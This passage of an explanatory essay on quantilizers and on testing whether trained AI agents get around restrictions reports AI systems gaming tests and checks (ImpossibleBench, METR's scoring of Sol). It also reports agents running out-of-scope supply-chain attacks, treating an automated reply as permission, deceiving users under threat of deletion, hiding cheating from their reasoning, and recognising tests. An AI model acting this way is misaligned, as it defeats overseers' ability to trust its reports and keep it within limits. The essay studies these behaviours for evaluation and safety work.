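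*Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* claims that a quantilizer can nevertheless be reflectively stable, and that it would keep randomizing however intelligent it became. An infrafunction generalizes an ordinary utility function. For a quantilizer, it can represent a set of utility functions that stay close to the stated one on average under the base distribution. The agent judges each policy by whichever function in the set scores it lowest. Arbital similarly describes an adversary that can make improbable outcomes arbitrarily bad, so the agent does better to spread its choices.

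The earlier buyers haggle and ask for sign-off 29 per cent of the time and split 1 per cent of the time. Suppose the utility function is wrong by at most 0.05 on average over everything they do. All the error might fall on splitting, which would then be overrated by 0.05/0.01 = 5 points, so always splitting guarantees only 101 − 5 = 96. Always haggling and asking for sign-off guarantees 100 − 0.05/0.29, or about 99.83. Splitting one time in 30 and otherwise haggling and asking for sign-off guarantees about 99.87, so switching from this mixture to either fixed plan would lower the agent's guarantee.

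In a comment on *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*, a reader welcomes infrafunctions as a description of mild optimizers' goals but objects that most of the difficulty lies in establishing the assumed bound. In the example, somebody has to know that the average error is at most 0.05. The reader argues that simple distributions over policies don't clearly separate policies that create optimizers from policies that don't, so the ones that do tend to dominate the top of the ranking. On this view, the mathematics gives the agent a reason to keep quantilizing only if its designers have already found a base distribution that solves the delegation problem.

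### Recursive quantilization

Abram Demski (2020) explored in *Recursive Quantilizers II* what would happen if a quantilizer helped to choose its own base distribution and utility function. He wanted a system that could improve every part of its reasoning, including how it interprets human feedback. The objects it selects are question-answering systems, and the ideal version works as follows:

1. People supply a safe distribution over question-answering systems and a value function for judging them.
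2. Quantilizing with these produces a distribution over better systems.
3. The next round draws two systems from that distribution, takes a value function from one and a safe distribution from the other, and quantilizes again.
4. The rounds continue until another one changes nothing.

The draws are independent, so no system judges itself. Human feedback directly shapes the first round, while later rounds may use a less literal interpretation of it. A practical version would train an efficient approximation of each round's result before the next round begins.

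Demski then gives reasons to doubt that quantilizers are the right starting point. The usual cap on risk applies to each round separately. If catastrophe has a probability of one in a million under the safe distribution and q = 0.01, one round's risk is at most 1 in 10,000. But the caps add up, and after enough rounds they guarantee nothing. Better value functions might make each round safer than the last, and if the risk halved each round, the total would stay below 2 in 10,000 however many rounds there were. Demski considers such a halving rule but sees no clear argument that the improvement would be large enough. The systems would also have to estimate the risk themselves, and one bad estimate could be catastrophic.

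Random choices can also cause values to drift. A poor value function selects a poor system, which then supplies the value function or safe distribution for the next round, and the error may go uncorrected. For example, if purchasing systems are chosen in one round by how seldom the manager complains, the next round may favour systems that the manager seldom hears from.

The amount of optimization needed is another obstacle. If only one system in a million is both capable and aligned with what people want, q must be about one in a million to find it. But equally coherent systems with the wrong values may be just as common. The cap on the risk would then be 100 per cent or more, so the guarantee would offer no protection even in the first round.

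In a comment on his own post, Demski suggests starting from a trusted system and sampling only systems close to it. Catastrophic changes would then have to be rare only among those systems. He would measure closeness by the systems' answers, since a small change to a neural network's parameters might reverse its values. Yet even one changed answer could lead to catastrophe later, because a system might keep its own value function but prefer a successor with the opposite one. For example, a purchasing agent could ask for sign-off on every order, as its predecessor did, and differ only in choosing a successor that splits orders to avoid sign-off.

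## Testing trained agents

Carey knew the value of q for every quantilizer he tested, and Cohen and colleagues knew the KL limit, in nats, on their agents. A company that buys a trained language model to do its purchasing gets no such figure. If the model asks for sign-off 98 times in 100, the company has to work out why from the model's behaviour, because the reason determines what will happen when the model has more to gain from splitting orders to avoid sign-off, or when a stronger model replaces it.

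### Varying the gain

The most direct test keeps the task the same and changes only what the agent gains by getting around the restriction. The company could copy its ordering system and run the chair purchase many times, with the honest plan always saving 100. It could make splitting the purchase save 95, 101, 110 or 200 by changing the discount that lapses while the manager decides. The version where splitting saves only 95 is a control, because an agent that splits there as often as elsewhere is not responding to the gain and may just have a habit of placing small orders.

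The company would then repeat the runs with a hint that small orders don't reach the manager, with more computation, and with a stronger model.

| Why the agent sometimes complies | As the gain rises | After the hint | With more computation or a stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has slack and uses it to comply | Splits once the gain exceeds the slack | No change | No change, unless it finds a more profitable split |
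| Its estimates are noisy | Splits gradually more often | No change if it already knew | Splits more often if the noise shrinks |
| It has not thought of splitting | Little change | Splits much more often | Splits more often |
| It respects the rule at any price | No change | No change | No change, if the stronger model has the same disposition |

A quantilizer's rate of splitting would jump when the gain became positive and then stay level. A policy under a fixed KL penalty would instead start at its imitator's rate and split more often as the gain rose.

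Testing at only one gain can't show why an agent complies. An agent that complies in every run at a gain of 1 might have a slack of 2, might follow the rule however large the gain, or might never have thought of splitting.

### Failing to find and declining

An agent splits an order deliberately only if it thinks of doing so and then goes ahead:

P(split) = P(find) × P(split, once found)

Suppose two agents each split 20 of 1,000 orders, one order per run. One agent thought of splitting in only 20 runs and did it each time, while the other thought of it in every run and declined 980 times. If stronger versions always think of splitting but otherwise choose as before, the first agent will split every order and the second will still split 2 per cent.

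*SchemeArena* (2026), a set of tests for covert misbehaviour, similarly measures how often agents misbehave of their own accord separately from how often they succeed when given guidance. The hint in the purchasing test serves as this kind of guidance, though an agent might take it as permission.

Reading the agent's written reasoning is less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, looked for rule-breaking in its own cybersecurity tests. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. Models that did consider whether an action would be cheating sometimes refrained and sometimes went ahead. When asked afterwards, models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. A transcript in which the purchasing agent considers splitting and rejects it is therefore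 fair evidence that it declined to split, but a transcript that never mentions splitting is little evidence either way.

Protection that depends on failing to find a route can end with the next model. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed to break into every time. Two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run. Breaking in was the assigned task, so the result is about ability and not about willingness to break rules. (A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.)

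AISI reports that raising the limit on an agent's computation changes which tasks it can solve. Testers who set a low limit could therefore conclude that an agent respects its restrictions when it only lacked the computation to find a way around them.

### How often current agents circumvent restrictions

Some of the clearest rates of cheating come from programming. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the automatic tests that check an agent's code so that the tests contradicted the written task. The researchers told the agents to follow the written task, so any agent that passed must have cheated. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of tasks from larger software projects but only 2.9 per cent of short problems altered in the same way.

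No compliant plan can pass these tests. For example, the chairs must arrive by Friday, but the manager is away until Monday. If the agent's goal is to pass, it therefore gains as much from cheating as the task allows.

A second version of the benchmark gave the agents tests that contradicted one another. The table shows how often two OpenAI models cheated on it.

| Tasks and instructions | GPT-5 | o3 |
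|---|---|---|
| Short problems, loose instructions | over 85% | over 85% |
| Short problems, strict instructions | 1% | 33% |
| Larger projects, strict instructions | 54% | 49% |
| Larger projects, with an option to stop and alert a person | 9% | 12% |

GPT-5 could cheat on most of the short problems, so inability does not explain its 1 per cent cheating rate under strict instructions. It either declined to cheat or never looked for a way, because the instructions told it to stop and report faulty tests. Designers want this kind of shortfall, because it reduces circumvention while making no significant difference to performance on the original problems.

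Being less competent overall did not give the same protection. With several attempts per task, the models Zhong and colleagues tested solved an average of 83 per cent of the ordinary software tasks and cheated on 38 per cent of the impossible ones. With a single attempt, the figures were 80 and 33 per cent. The extra attempts raised the cheating rate slightly more than the honest success rate.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran into cheating while measuring GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human time) that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. The estimate depends heavily on how one scores those attempts:

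| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. But Sol found many ways to cheat even though it was far from optimal, completing only about half of its 11-hour tasks honestly. The table also gives a rough idea of how much cheating could add to a test score, but not of how much Sol valued the score.

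A September 2026 AISI study tested whether OpenAI models would attack simulated software outside the permitted scope of a security exercise. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block this activity. Astra still occasionally completed an attack when AISI rewrote the instructions to make the scope clearer.

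These figures don't show that Astra is more willing than Sol to break rules, because a completed attack also takes skill, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as a significant step up in cyber capability. Astra also often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

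The set-up probably made the gain large, too. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that AISI gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts. An agent that reads about such failures has reason to expect less from the permitted routes.

If agents complied only because they couldn't find a way around the rules, stronger models should cheat more. AISI found that every model it examined for cheating sometimes tried to cheat, with no clear trend as capability rose. It suggests that training methods substantially affect this behaviour. *ImpossibleBench* found that more capable models generally cheated more, but that newer Claude models from Anthropic cheated less than an older one.

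### Gains that agents leave alone

Serious violations appear to be much rarer in more ordinary work. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in OpenAI's own simulation of 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 of the more serious flags, or about one per 1,600 tasks, and Sol received 73. Astra did better than Sol in this simulation but worse in AISI's study.

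The two results are compatible. Most tasks probably offer little reason to break a rule, whereas AISI built a situation that offered one. OpenAI also counted flagged behaviour, while AISI counted completed attacks. The company cannot predict from either rate how its agent will behave at a gain of 1 or 100. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

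Researchers sometimes struggle to get any violations. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) typically saw none in the first versions of their tests and had to modify the tests to produce some. Another team put models in four realistic settings with strong incentives to deceive, such as the threat of deletion. The rates were close to zero, except for 3 per cent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro in one setting.

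A rate of zero may mean that the agent passed up a gain or that there was no gain to pass up. A model whose utility doesn't depend on whether it is deleted loses nothing by allowing deletion. The experimenter sets the incentive, but only the agent's own utility function, if it has one, determines the gain g.

### Experiments that come close to varying the gain

Järviniemi and colleagues varied twelve features of eleven simulated workplaces and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models. One feature was whether an unsanctioned act would achieve its purpose. An agent that chooses acts for their results gains nothing from one that would fail. Changing this feature made little difference to the models' behaviour, which the researchers read as some evidence that consequences don't strongly drive it. However, they don't know whether the models detected the change, which was often subtler than the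 others.

Giving the model a goal, or making its goal conflict with what people wanted, had larger effects, but even these have innocent explanations. In one setting, recent Claude models failed to send an urgent email mainly when there was a conflict, often because they first asked the user for clarification.

The team that used four realistic settings found a stronger response to incentives. With added instructions from a commercial product, Gemini 3 Pro deceived its user in 59 per cent of runs. This fell to 3 per cent without the threat of deletion, and to 7 per cent when the model's analysis was only one of many inputs to the decision. These drops suggest that the agent was responding to what it stood to gain, but gain alone is hard to square with the effect of removing tools. Removing a single file-editing tool also reduced the rate to 7 per cent, while with every tool removed the rate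 was 63 per cent.

Giving GPT-5 the option to stop and alert a person lowered its cheating from 54 to 9 per cent. The option may have reduced the gain from cheating by offering the agent an acceptable alternative to failure. But adding it also changed the instructions, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

Experimenters can also change the gain by accident. In an earlier AISI exercise, agents took unsanctioned action against real targets. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that configuration errors sometimes led agents to wrongly believe that no permitted solution existed. If the purchasing agent wrongly believes that the manager will never reply, it values the honest plan at 0 instead of 100, and its perceived gain from splitting rises from 1 to 101. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks encourage rule-breaking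 but do not fully explain what happened.

These experiments can't be used to estimate any model's slack, because none measures g in units of the agent's own utility and each compares only a few incentives. If an experiment tests two levels of gain, for example, an agent that splits only above a threshold can look the same as one that splits gradually more often as the gain rises.

### Awareness, unclear rules and small samples

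AISI describes evaluation awareness as a model recognising a test and behaving differently as a result. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, another evaluator, found such awareness in 41.1 per cent of samples from Astra at high reasoning effort.

An agent's suspicion that it is being tested could bias the test in either direction. A purchasing agent that suspects a test may ask the manager because it expects someone to check, or split the order because it thinks the company is imaginary. In four incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it was connected to the open internet. These incidents are weak evidence of what the model would do if it knew the targets were real.

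An agent's awareness that it is being tested may also change with the size of the gain. Järviniemi and colleagues found that whether an unsanctioned act would work affected how often recent Claude models mentioned being tested, about as much as a conflict of goals did. If the company offers its agent a saving of £5,000 on £2,700 worth of chairs, the agent may respond to the implausibility of the offer instead of the money.

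An agent may also break an unclear restriction without choosing to, because it misunderstands it, so the company should check that its agent can state the sign-off rule correctly. OpenAI notes that in AISI's earlier exercise, nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use the internet.

Tests also need many runs. After 100 runs without a split, the agent's true rate could still be about 3 per cent. An 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a rate of 1 per cent from one of 2 per cent requires about 2,300 runs at each gain. Such numbers are hard to reach with long tasks, and according to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. On a much larger scale, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged. The review found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity.

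Even a large sample can mislead if the company keeps adjusting the test until splits appear. Suppose it tries twenty versions at a gain of 1, picks the one with the most splits, and then removes the gain. The rate of splits will probably fall even if the gain had no effect, because the company picked that version partly because chance had raised its count. To limit this problem, Järviniemi and colleagues judged their adjustments on randomly chosen models and combinations of features.

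METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt and that OpenAI had caught it. METR says it could become more concerned if later models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

### Whether safety training lasts

An agent trained to follow a rule may stop following it after further training. Earlier studies found that further training, sometimes on harmless data, made chat models more willing to answer harmful requests. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, expected the same effect in agents that use tools but did not find it.

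Plaut used four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and a benchmark of 144 simulated tasks. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky to carry out carelessly, such as raising a patient's medication without being told the new dose. The models tended to act at once instead of gathering information, so he first trained them for safety and then for helpfulness. He measured how much of the safety gain remained:

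persistence = (safety after both − safety after helpfulness only) / (safety after safety only − safety after helpfulness only)

A value of 1 means that the helpfulness training did no damage, and 0 means that it undid the safety training completely. The average was 0.84, and individual models and settings ranged from 0.64 to 1.05. Later safety training removed almost all of the effect of helpfulness training, with averages of 0.11 and 0.04 at the two training strengths he tried.

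The company could apply the same measure to split orders. Suppose its agent splits 60 per cent of orders after helpfulness training alone and 10 per cent after safety training alone. A persistence of 0.84 would then mean that it splits 18 per cent after safety training followed by helpfulness training. Most of the protection would remain, but the agent would split nearly twice as many orders as it did after safety training alone.

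Across all of Plaut's training runs, models that became safer tended to become less helpful, even when trained on both goals together. The trade-off isn't inevitable, since OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored well on both.

Plaut cautions that he tested one benchmark, one training method and no model near the state of the art, and that his helpfulness training may have been ineffective. That training also used a fixed set of better and worse examples. An agent rewarded for every pound it saves could learn by trial and error that splitting orders saves money, and Plaut did not test whether safety training would survive that kind of learning.
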